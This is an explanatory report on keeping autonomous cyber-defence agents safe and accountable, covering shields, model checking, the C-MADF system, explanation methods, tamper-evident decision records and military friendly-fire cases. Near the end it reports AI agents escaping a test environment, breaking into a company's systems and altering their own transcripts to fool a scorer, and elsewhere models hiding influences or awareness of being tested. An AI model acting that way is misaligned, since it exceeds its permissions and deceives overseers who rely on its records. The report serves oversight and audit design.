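A Simplex monitor takes control away from the learned component altogether, whereas a shield leaves it in control but restricts its options. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes placing the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces a chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

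A shield should block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable, as well as those that break a rule immediately. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. For a network example, suppose a company has three login servers running, at least one must always work, and an attacker can crash at most one at a time. The agent isolates one, which leaves two. Isolating another would still leave one working, so a simple check of the rule would allow it. A shield would block it, because the attacker could then crash the last server and the agent could not prevent that.

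A program computes the shield by treating the problem as a game between the defender and its environment. It first marks every state in which the rule is broken. Then it marks every state from which the environment can reach a marked state whatever the defender does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in unmarked states.

Most of the experiments use toy worlds. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to cross a slippery grid beside lava. Shielded agents fell into the lava only a few times and earned high rewards early. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, so a vendor's high average score doesn't show a buyer that a system is safe.

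The shield's weak point is that it needs a model of how the world responds. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees during and after training, but only if the builder already knows how actions lead to unsafe states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that builders seldom know this. Its shield uses a range of probabilities for each outcome, estimated from samples, and guards against the worst case within that range. This works better for ordinary uncertainty than for attackers, who can behave in ways that no sample contained.

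### One property, checked in every state

Consider a rule that a hospital might want its gate to enforce: no machine is isolated before two independent pieces of evidence are collected. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the rule for a machine m is:

G( isolated(m) → host(m) ∧ network(m) )

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and". host(m) becomes true when a sensor on the machine reports evidence of an attack, and network(m) when the network equipment does. Both stay true until staff close the case, which also reconnects the machine.

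With three yes-or-no facts, one machine has eight conceivable states. If the gate works, it can only ever be in five of them:

| State | Host evidence | Network evidence | Isolated | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No | No | No | Either piece of evidence arrives |
| Host only | Yes | No | No | Network evidence arrives |
| Network only | No | Yes | No | Host evidence arrives |
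| Both | Yes | Yes | No | The agent isolates the machine |
| Isolated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Staff close the case |

Staff can close the case at any point, which returns the machine to "clear". The other three conceivable states, in which the machine is isolated on one piece of evidence or none, break the rule.

A model checker is a program that searches every reachable state. For example, a network of two machines, a laptop and the laboratory server, has 64 conceivable states. The checker starts with both machines clear, lists every state that one step can produce, then every state that one more step can produce, and continues until it finds nothing new. It finds 25 states, which are all the combinations of five states for each machine, and the rule holds because none of them breaks it.

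During the search, the checker assumes that the agent might attempt any action at any moment, so the 25 states cover every model that the hospital might put behind the gate. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this assumption as treating the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle". Established checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV handle more complicated rules by building a small machine that recognises violations, then searching for a run of the system that this machine accepts.

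Now suppose a developer adds a convenience to the gate: when the agent isolates a machine, the gate also isolates any machine that recently exchanged files with it. The checker now refutes the rule and prints a counterexample:

1. Host evidence arrives for the laptop.
2. Network evidence arrives for the laptop.
3. The agent isolates the laptop, and the gate isolates the server too, with no evidence against it.

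A test with a single machine would have missed this. The developer can fix it by requiring separate evidence for each machine, then run the check again.

The number of reachable states grows quickly, from about 9.8 million with ten machines to about 95 trillion with twenty. But if permission to isolate a machine depends only on facts about that machine, checking one machine is enough for all of them. The file-sharing rule broke this independence. A builder who wants a provable gate should avoid rules that link machines, or keep the link small, such as a single counter that limits isolations per hour.

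The formula is also incomplete, because a gate that never allows isolation would satisfy it. The hospital needs a second rule requiring the gate to let the agent isolate the machine once both pieces of evidence are present.

### C-MADF: a constrained agent for cyber defence

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system called the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF). The system is meant to stop attackers from tricking an automatic defence into harmful responses by tampering with some of the data it receives.

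The system first learns a causal model from past records of processes, logins and network traffic. An algorithm connects every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are statistically independent after accounting for other variables. It then works out the direction of the remaining links, which gives a model of what normally causes what. Heavy traffic from a machine with no matching process activity, for instance, contradicts the model and may mean that someone has forged the data.

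C-MADF turns the causal model into a map of permitted transitions between stages of an investigation, such as alert, evidence gathering, containment and resolution. The agent may move to a stage only if the move fits a predefined list of stages and the evidence that the causal model requires is in place, so it cannot jump from the initial alert to "threat mitigated". The agent has 18 actions, and before it chooses one, the system gives zero probability to those that the map forbids at the current stage. This makes the map a shield of the kind that sits before the learner. When the system has low confidence in a transition, it leaves it open but watches more closely, and it may call a person.

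Two policies then evaluate the permitted actions. The Blue policy earns most of its reward by stopping threats. The Red policy earns reward for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence and for requiring more evidence when the situation is unclear. Despite its name, it does not play the attacker. A divergence score measures how far the two policies disagree.

A second score, the Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS), helps decide when to involve a person:

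ETS = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

The weights add up to 1, and each part runs from 0 to 1. Clarity is high when a few features account for the decision and small changes in the input don't alter it. Completeness is high when the agent was trained on similar situations and draws on varied evidence. Confidence is high when the Blue policy's estimates are stable and the Red policy agrees. If ETS falls below one threshold, or divergence rises above another, the system passes the case to a person.

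A builder who copies this design should set a separate minimum for each part of ETS, because ETS is a weighted sum and a high score in one part can offset a low score in another. With equal weights, perfect clarity and completeness and a confidence of only 0.4 give 0.80, close to the 0.82 that passes without escalation in the paper's illustration. The builder should also make sure that the ETS and divergence checks both come before an action such as isolating a server. In the published algorithm, the system will "simulate or execute" the action before it computes ETS, although according to the text, high divergence suspends execution.

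Zhang and colleagues make clear that they did not search every state, although the titles of such work can suggest a fuller proof. Their main theorem bounds the average number of moves that the learned map permits but the true causes do not. If each step has at most a probability ρ of being such a move, an investigation of T steps contains at most ρT of them on average. With ρ at 1% and 20 steps, that is at most 0.2 per investigation. The theorem assumes a value for ρ, which the paper does not measure.

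They also suggest a rule that a model checker could test later:

G( uncertain → F escalated )

F means "eventually", so whenever the system is highly uncertain, it must at some point call a person. The rule would permit it to isolate the laboratory server first and call someone an hour later. A stricter version uses U, "until", and ¬, "not":

G( uncertain → (¬disrupt U escalated) )

Under this rule the system takes no disruptive action until it has called someone.

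Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public collection of attack and normal traffic from connected devices in a laboratory. They compared it with three recent intrusion detectors and with versions of C-MADF that each lacked one component. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and F1 is an average of the two. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.

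| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 0.997 | 0.961 | 0.979 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 0.985 | 0.941 | 0.962 | 8.4% |
| BiLSTM IDS | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 9.7% |
| DUGAT-LSTM | 0.979 | 0.905 | 0.941 | 11.2% |
| C-MADF without the Red policy | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the Blue policy | 0.957 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 25.1% |
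| C-MADF without the causal model | 0.903 | 0.959 | 0.930 | 59.4% |

The last row is the best evidence that the causal constraints matter, since removing them multiplies the false-positive rate by 33. However, all three reduced versions have higher false-positive rates than the ordinary detectors, so a builder who adopts only part of the design may end up worse off than with a standard product. The averages come from three runs, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for every measure, so the standard deviation for the false-positive rate of 0.018 could be about as large as the rate itself.

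The test also scored labels on recorded traffic, so C-MADF's responses could not disconnect a machine or interrupt a user's service. The results therefore help show whether C-MADF recognises attacks, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether its responses are safe.

### The same rates on an ordinary network

A precision of 0.997 suggests that almost every alarm is real, but precision depends on how common attacks are. If a is the share of cases that are attacks, then:

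precision = recall × a / (recall × a + false-positive rate × (1 − a))

Zhang and colleagues explain how they split the data but don't give the number of attacks in the test set. Solving the formula for a with their C-MADF figures gives about 86%. The other six rows of the table give about 85%, and the values should be similar if all the figures come from one test set.

On such data, a detector that labelled everything an attack would have a precision of 0.86, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.93. The weakest of the three rival detectors scores 0.941. Precision and F1 are therefore nearly useless for comparing systems here, and the false-positive rate is more informative.

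Now take a network with 100 attacks in a million events, and assume that the rates stay the same:

| | C-MADF | Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that raise an alarm | 96 | 94 |
| Harmless events that raise an alarm | about 18,000 | about 84,000 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 0.1% |

C-MADF is almost five times as precise as the best competing system, but it still raises about 187 false alarms for every real one. Only about 0.5% of its alarms are real, far below the 4% threshold for isolating a workstation in the earlier example. If each isolation wasted or saved as many hours as in that example, the agent would waste about 36,000 hours of work to save 4,800.

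The rule about two pieces of evidence improves precision when the detectors make their mistakes independently. If two such detectors each have C-MADF's rates, they both raise an alarm for 92 of the 100 attacks but for only about 324 harmless events. Precision rises to 22%, which makes isolating the workstation worthwhile. But if the detectors read the same log, they make the same mistakes, and precision falls back to 0.5%. The model checker would confirm the rule in either case, because the formula names only host and network and doesn't specify whether their errors are related.

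C-MADF is designed to investigate alerts that another tool has already selected, so a million raw events may also be the wrong comparison. If one alert in 20 were a real attack, the same rates would give a precision of 74%. But a harmless event that triggers an alert looks more like an attack than the average harmless event does, so the false-positive rate would probably be higher than 1.8%. Buyers should ask for the false-positive rate on their own alerts and the number of real attacks among them.

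Zhang and colleagues say that one benchmark cannot show that the agent would respond dependably in real conditions, and they present their results as support for a design principle. The comparison without the causal model gives some support to that principle, but it does not justify letting the agent isolate machines by itself.

### What proofs about neural networks can cover

Proving properties of the learned component directly would be better than restricting its actions, and it is possible for small networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes the usual methods. One is to write the network, the system it controls and the desired condition as a single logical formula, then use a solver to search for an input that breaks the condition. Another is to check the network's output at a grid of points. If engineers know how fast the output can change,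 and the output at each point is safe by a margin larger than any change possible before the next point, then the outputs between the points are safe too.

The paper applies such checks to neural certificates, which are networks trained to produce evidence that a controller is safe, for example a number that must fall at every step. Checking a certificate for all states in advance takes a lot of computation, so the paper's method checks it while the system runs.

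These methods need a condition that can be written as a formula. For a balancing rod, the condition could be "stays within 20 degrees of vertical". A solver could perhaps show that no small error in a radar measurement changes how a compact classifier labels a track. For a language model that reads logs, the desired condition is "isolates a machine only if that machine is under attack", but nobody has a formula for being under attack. The model is also far too large for these solvers. As of October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts as out of reach, and it recommends a Simplex arrangement to protect them while they run.

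### When the model is wrong

A proof about a gate applies to a description of the gate and its surroundings, so it is only as reliable as the assumptions in that description. Fisher and colleagues give an example from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, found with a tool that generates random test programs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Those bugs were in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. The proof was still worth having, because six years of computer time turned up no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, where the tool had found bugs in every other compiler.

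For a hospital, the description includes a plan of the network. Suppose the plan lists port 14 on a switch as belonging to one laptop, and a model checker has confirmed that the agent can never disconnect a patient monitor. A technician then runs out of sockets, plugs a hub into port 14 and connects a monitor to it. When the agent closes the port to isolate the laptop, the monitor also loses its connection, even though all the software has behaved as proved.

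An outside assessor should therefore ask for the list of assumptions behind each proof and a test for each one. Staff can test the network plan by closing each port during maintenance and recording what stops communicating. The assessor can test the transitions by replaying a month of network records through the model and looking for any step the model does not allow, since one such step shows that the model is wrong. A tester can check whether two sources of evidence are independent by taking over one log server and trying to make both sources report an attack on a healthy machine.

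## Making decisions explainable and keeping records

A gate can prove that an agent stayed within its permissions, but it can't show why the agent chose one permitted action over another. Suppose that at 02:14 the example hospital's agent asks to isolate server 12, the laboratory-results server. The analyst on duty has a minute or two to approve or refuse, so they need an explanation they can understand within seconds. The next morning, an engineer has hours to work out whether the agent would do the same again. If a patient was harmed, an investigator may have to reconstruct what happened months later, after the vendor has replaced the model. Patients and staff need a plain account of what happened and who is responsible.

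### Measurable levels for each group

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, turns these different needs into levels an assessor can check. It sets five levels for each category of stakeholder, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which covers users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Level 0 means no transparency. For each higher level, the assessor checks only whether the system demonstrably has the required property.

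The levels for investigators build on one another. In the draft's version for robots, level 1 is a device that records the robot's surroundings. Level 2 is a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements. Level 3 puts the log in a standard format and adds high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. The levels for users are separate options: a manual, an interactive simulation, a "why did you just do that?" function, and a "what would you do if…?" function. The draft defines no level 5 for users.

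Adapted to the hospital's agent, an assessment might look like this:

| Group | Level reached | Evidence | What a higher level needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (the analysts) | 1 and 3 | A manual, and a "why" button beside each proposal | A "what if" function (level 4) |
| Public (patients and other staff) | 1 | A disconnected computer shows a message that an automatic system disconnected it | Information about the data the agent collects (level 2) |
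| Certifiers | 2 | A description of the system and of how the vendor validated it | A simulation of the system (level 3) |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log of inputs, commands, actions and main decisions in a standard format | The reasons for each decision (level 4) |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1 | The vendor's certificate for quality management | An ethical risk assessment (level 2) |

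A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor's claim of compliance alone. Winfield and colleagues themselves say that such a claim would be misleading without the level for each group. They recommend using a risk assessment to choose the levels. An agent that can cut off laboratory results should probably reach level 4 for investigators, but this one does not.

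The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, so a false explanation should not count as transparency. But it is much easier to check that a "why" button exists than to check that its answers are true. In 2021, such a button was beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made it easy to produce an answer, but that answer may not reflect the actual causes of the decision.

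### Four ways to explain one decision

Suppose the agent proposes isolation when it puts the probability of an attack above 0.91, the threshold worked out earlier for a hospital server. For server 12 it gives 0.94. Two facts stand out: a remote-administration tool is running on the server, and the server is sending data to an unfamiliar address. An engineer replays the decision with each fact replaced by its usual value:

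| Remote tool running | Unfamiliar traffic | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.94 |

**Feature attribution** divides the score among the facts used to calculate it. SHAP, the best-known method, uses Shapley values from game theory. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each fact contributes. The remote tool adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.74 if it comes second, so its share is 0.47. The traffic adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.64 if it comes second, so its share is 0.37. The two shares add up to 0.84, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.94. Twenty facts have more than two quintillion possible orders, so for larger models the software has to use shortcuts or estimate from a sample.

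The engineer can test whether an attribution is faithful by removing the named cause and checking whether the decision changes. Without the remote tool, the probability falls to 0.20 and the agent no longer proposes isolation. One success proves little, because removing almost any fact might have changed the decision. An assessor should repeat the test on, say, 200 past decisions and compare the results with those from removing a random fact. If removing the top-ranked fact reverses 150 decisions and removing a random one reverses 140, the ranking is barely better than choosing a fact at random.

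This test can mislead in two ways. Removing a fact may create a situation that never occurs, such as a remote-administration session with no network traffic, and the model's output for it may be meaningless. Also, if two inputs reflect the same event, removing only one may not change the decision, even though the event caused it.

**A counterfactual** gives a small change that would have led to a different decision: "The agent would not have proposed isolation if the remote tool had not been running." This is more useful at 02:14, because the analyst can call the technician and ask about the tool. It also shows that the tool was necessary for the decision, which a share of 0.47 does not. The engineer can test a counterfactual by feeding the changed input to the same model. Staging the change on a copy of the network is a better test, because an agent that acts in several steps might have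 acted differently earlier and never reached the same point.

**An imitation tree** describes the agent's general behaviour. Developers run the trained policy through thousands of situations, record what it does in each, and train a small decision tree to make the same choices. One branch might propose isolation when the remote tool is running, the traffic is unfamiliar and no maintenance is due. Developers usually measure the tree's faithfulness by how often it matches the policy in new situations, but this average can hide mismatches on rare decisions. If the policy isolates a server in 60 of 10,000 situations, a tree that never isolates one can still match it 99.4% of the time. An assessor should therefore measure agreement separately for the actions that do the most harm.

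If the tree performs well enough, the owner can deploy it instead of the policy, and the explanation is then exact, but the tree may perform worse than the policy. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) reviewed research from a British defence programme, including a model that combined a neural network with logical rules. Users could question the model about individual cases, but it was poor at identifying malicious insiders. The researchers partly attributed this to malicious and innocent users behaving alike, so the result doesn't show how much the readable design reduced accuracy.

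The same programme found that Shapley values, replays of the scenario and reward decomposition could help explain why a reinforcement-learning defender acted. Reward decomposition splits the agent's expected reward into its parts. With the earlier penalties of 500 units for wrongly isolating the server and 50 for waiting during an attack, a 94% probability of attack gives an expected loss of 30 from isolating and 47 from waiting. An analyst who thinks 500 is too low can see that the decision depends on that figure.

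Revell also advises evaluators to judge the agent's performance separately from the quality of its explanations. A faithful explanation of a foolish decision is still a good explanation, because an engineer can use it to find what to fix. Clarity is also separate from faithfulness, since the clarity part of C-MADF's escalation score could be high for an explanation that named the wrong cause.

**Written reasoning** is the text a language model produces while reaching a decision. It reads like an analyst's note, so readers may treat it as one. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that models write almost as fluently when they lack good grounds as when they have them. People say "I don't know" and ask for help in ways their colleagues have learned to recognize.

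Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by introducing a known influence and checking whether the text mentions it. In the Anthropic study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%.

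Those models date from early 2025 and the questions were multiple-choice, so the percentages may not hold for a current agent reading logs. The method still carries over well. The hospital's engineer could replay 100 old cases with an added line in which a scanner labels server 12 "critical risk", and count how often the agent changes its proposal without mentioning the scanner in its reasoning.

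Newer models may be harder to check this way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. An owner should therefore repeat the planted-cause test whenever the vendor changes the model.

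The alternative is to read the model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe in words the numbers inside the original, and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model believed that someone was testing it but did not say so, and the researchers checked those findings by other means. A readable description can still be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful wording.

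In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools of this kind already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also mostly unavailable to hospitals, because a customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity. A hospital can ask the developer whether it monitors that activity and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm.

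### Whether explanations improve decisions

DARPA ran a research programme on explainable AI (XAI) from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews the programme's user studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse.

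Later experiments give reason to distrust preference as a measure. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Every version of the model made the same kind of prediction, but only some participants could see its inner workings. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the inner workings were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.

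In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

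Neither study's participants were security analysts or weapons operators, who have training and more at stake. The evidence from cyber defence is more limited. Revell's poster describes user evaluations, some anecdotal, in which explanations of why an agent acted needed to come with context and possible remedies. The explanations also needed different designs for following an attack step by step and for reviewing it afterwards. The poster gives no figures on whether the explanations helped analysts make better decisions.

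A hospital can run its own trial. Suppose its analysts review 40 proposals to isolate the laboratory server, 30 of them right and 10 wrong, first without explanations and then, on a matched set, with them. These are invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 31 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
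| Harm, at 500 per wrongful isolation and 50 per missed attack | 1,800 | 2,650 |

The explanations raise accuracy slightly and increase the harm by almost half. A trial should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately and include enough wrong proposals to measure the difference reliably. Analysts' ratings of their own confidence cannot replace these counts.

### What a decision record contains

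An explanation helps the analyst for a few minutes, but an investigator needs the material to test it later. The record for server 12 could contain:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 UTC, and when the clock last agreed with a reference clock |
| Inputs | Every alert and network record the agent read, including those it gave little weight |
| Gaps | No data from the server's own sensor since 01:50 |
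| Versions | The exact model, instructions, threshold and permissions table in use |
| Confidence | 0.94, against a threshold of 0.91 |
| Options rejected | Blocking only remote administration, which would leave the outgoing traffic; continuing to watch |
| Authority | The "ask first" row for this server, and the name of the analyst who approved at 02:15:31 |
| Explanation | What the analyst saw on the screen, and the method that produced it |
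| Effect | Confirmation from the network equipment that it cut the connection at 02:15:40 |
| Outcome | Added later: a technician was installing an update, so this was a false positive |

Dykstra sets conditions for acting responsibly on incomplete understanding. One is that the remaining unknowns are visible, which is why the record has an entry for gaps. Another is that a particular person or group is responsible, which the entry for authority covers. Dykstra points out that an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for it to. He also proposes testing how well claims link to evidence. An assessor could take 50 statements from the agent's explanations and try to trace each one to an input in the record.

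The record should include the options the agent rejected, because the chosen action may look reasonable until someone sees the alternative. If blocking the remote tool and the unfamiliar address together would have stopped the attack without interrupting results, the investigator should ask why the agent never considered it. The record should also include each option's score, because the agent's written reason for rejecting an option, like any of its written reasoning, may not reflect how it actually decided.

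The agent should also record decisions to do nothing. Otherwise, someone investigating a missed attack will find an empty log and won't know whether the agent dismissed the evidence or never received it. Storage is seldom a good reason to keep fewer records, since a thousand decisions a day at five megabytes each come to about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Privacy is a better reason, because the inputs may include staff logins or patients' names. The owner needs rules on who can read them and when to delete them.

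Investigators need access to the model as well as the log. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the later investigation by the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun a decision with one input changed, which is the basic test of an explanation. A buyer should have the vendor keep every version it deploys for an agreed number of years. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, an investigator would also need to replay a decision many times and count how often each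 result occurs.

The transcripts were unreliable. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. Agents had successfully altered about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were all small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones. An agent defending a network also has the technical skill to alter its records, as does an intruder who takes over the agent.

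Tamper-evident storage makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint. The logging service calculates the fingerprint of each record from the record and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If someone later alters record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. An intruder who controls the logging service could recalculate the whole chain, so the service should send the latest fingerprint every few minutes to an outside organisation that the hospital's administrators can't control. If anyone then rewrote an older record, the recalculated chain wouldn't match the outside copy. The intruder could still change records made since the last copy without being detected. The chain also can't detect a record that was false when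 the agent wrote it, so the table includes confirmation from the network equipment.

An assessor can test in an afternoon whether the system detects tampering with its records. One person tries to change one record, delete another and insert a third, first with the agent's credentials and then with an administrator's. A colleague who doesn't know which records the first person chose then runs the integrity check, which must find all three alterations.

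### Two incidents in March 2026

In one air defence case, the public has no such record. On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived.

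"Air defences" can mean missile batteries or fighters. *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (New Lines Magazine, 5 March 2026) treated the incident as a warning about AI and said the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, a missile system that can engage aircraft automatically. It also mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter.

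Later accounts favour the explanation that a fighter shot down the three F-15Es. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a single F/A-18 shot down all three. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that specialists who studied images had concluded that an F/A-18's missile hit at least one of them. But Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026), written after an Iranian television interview on 17 June, still called the report of a single fighter uncorroborated.

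These accounts may not be independent. The congressional researchers whose tally Air Force Times described worked from news reports and official statements, without access to classified assessments, so an early leak can be repeated months later and mistaken for confirmation. Still, the fighter is the better-supported explanation, so the incident is poor evidence about automated batteries. Electronic equipment may still have contributed, because a pilot may fire based on an identification it provided.

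Military aircraft identify themselves by answering a coded radio query, using a system called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). New Lines Magazine asked whether the F-15s failed to answer or the Kuwaiti side failed to recognise the answer. A decision record that logged the query, the reply and what the operator saw would settle the question. Later accounts also differ on the date, because CENTCOM gave the time as 11:03 p.m. on 1 March in the eastern United States, which was 07:03 on 2 March in Kuwait.

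The official findings made public so far do not explain the mistake. CENTCOM said in March that the cause was under investigation, and Valduga reported in September that the public still had no full explanation of why someone misidentified the aircraft. The Pentagon's Inspector General published a quarterly review of the war that month, DoD OIG's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), but it is not an investigation of the shootdowns. CENTCOM was faster after an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, taking less than two days to blame "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That statement still does not explain why the other aircraft fired.

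In Bahrain, the evidence came from outside the military. In the early hours of 9 March, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. Bahraini authorities first said that an Iranian drone alone had caused the damage, and later that an interceptor had hit a drone. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that a Patriot interceptor from an American-operated battery had passed over the neighbourhood, and that its explosion probably did most of the damage.

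They worked from a video of the launch, pictures of the damage and satellite images. In the video, the interceptor disappears behind a building, and a flash follows 1.3 seconds later. From the building's height and position, they calculated that the interceptor was about 240 metres above sea level when it disappeared. At its estimated speed, it would have travelled another 1,400 to 1,700 metres before the flash. The damaged area was about 1,000 metres beyond the point where it disappeared if one launcher had fired it, and about 1,700 metres if another had. They could have identified the launcher from a single line of the battery's own log.

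Lewis and colleagues considered four explanations, and a good record could help to separate them:

| Explanation | What the battery's record might show |
|---|---|
| The second of two interceptors malfunctioned | Two launches at one target, and a flight path that departs from the second interceptor's commands |
| The interceptor hit a low-flying drone | A target over the neighbourhood, and a detonation at the same place and time |
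| The battery fired at a false radar signal | A target that no other sensor detected |
| The interceptor missed, and the drone exploded by itself | An interceptor still in flight after it had passed the target |

They think the first explanation is the most likely, largely because the explosion left no drone debris and no single point of impact. They also argue that if the battery did fire at a low target over houses, doing so was irresponsible. Their method can't show what the radar displayed, or whether a person or the software ordered the launch. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether to fix the missile, the software, the crew's training or the rules for firing.

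### Secrecy and access

Armed forces have good reason not to publish such logs, because an enemy could learn from them a radar's range and which targets it misses. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge the same conflict between transparency and security for autonomous systems in general, since withholding information is often a first line of defence. Counterfactual explanations are especially useful to an attacker. If the agent explains that it would not have proposed isolation without the remote tool, an intruder learns to use something else.

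Explanations can also leak a model's training data. Revell describes research on attackers who use explanations to reconstruct this data, which for a network defender could include details of the network. Combining two defences, one of which added noisy features, increased the reconstruction error by an average of 33%. That result was provisional, and the less accurate reconstruction may still reveal a lot.

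The usual answer is to give different groups different access. Dykstra recommends a different view for each role, and IEEE 7001 already scores transparency separately for each group. The hospital's analyst could see the counterfactual for the current alert, its engineer could see the model's inputs and scores, and an accredited investigator could see the complete record. Patients and staff could see which actions the agent may take, how often it has been wrong and how to complain, none of which would help an intruder much.

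Separate access only partly answers the objection. An intruder who steals an analyst's password can also read the analyst's explanations, and each additional reader adds another password that could be stolen. The owner can measure how much the explanations help an attacker by having outside testers run 50 attacks on a copy of the network with no inside information, and another 50 with the analyst's view. If the agent contains 42 of the first group and only 30 of the second, the view reveals too much, and the owner could remove exact thresholds from it or withhold the details until the case is closed. If the counts are about the same, the owner has little reason to keep the explanations from the analysts.

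Organisations may keep records secret for security or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Tamper-evident storage partly solves this, because a record's fingerprint reveals practically nothing about its contents. An air force could publish the fingerprint of a battery's log on the day of an incident and keep the log itself secret. Years later, it could show the log to a court or an allied government, which could confirm that nobody had changed it since that day.

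## Building the interface through which people oversee the system

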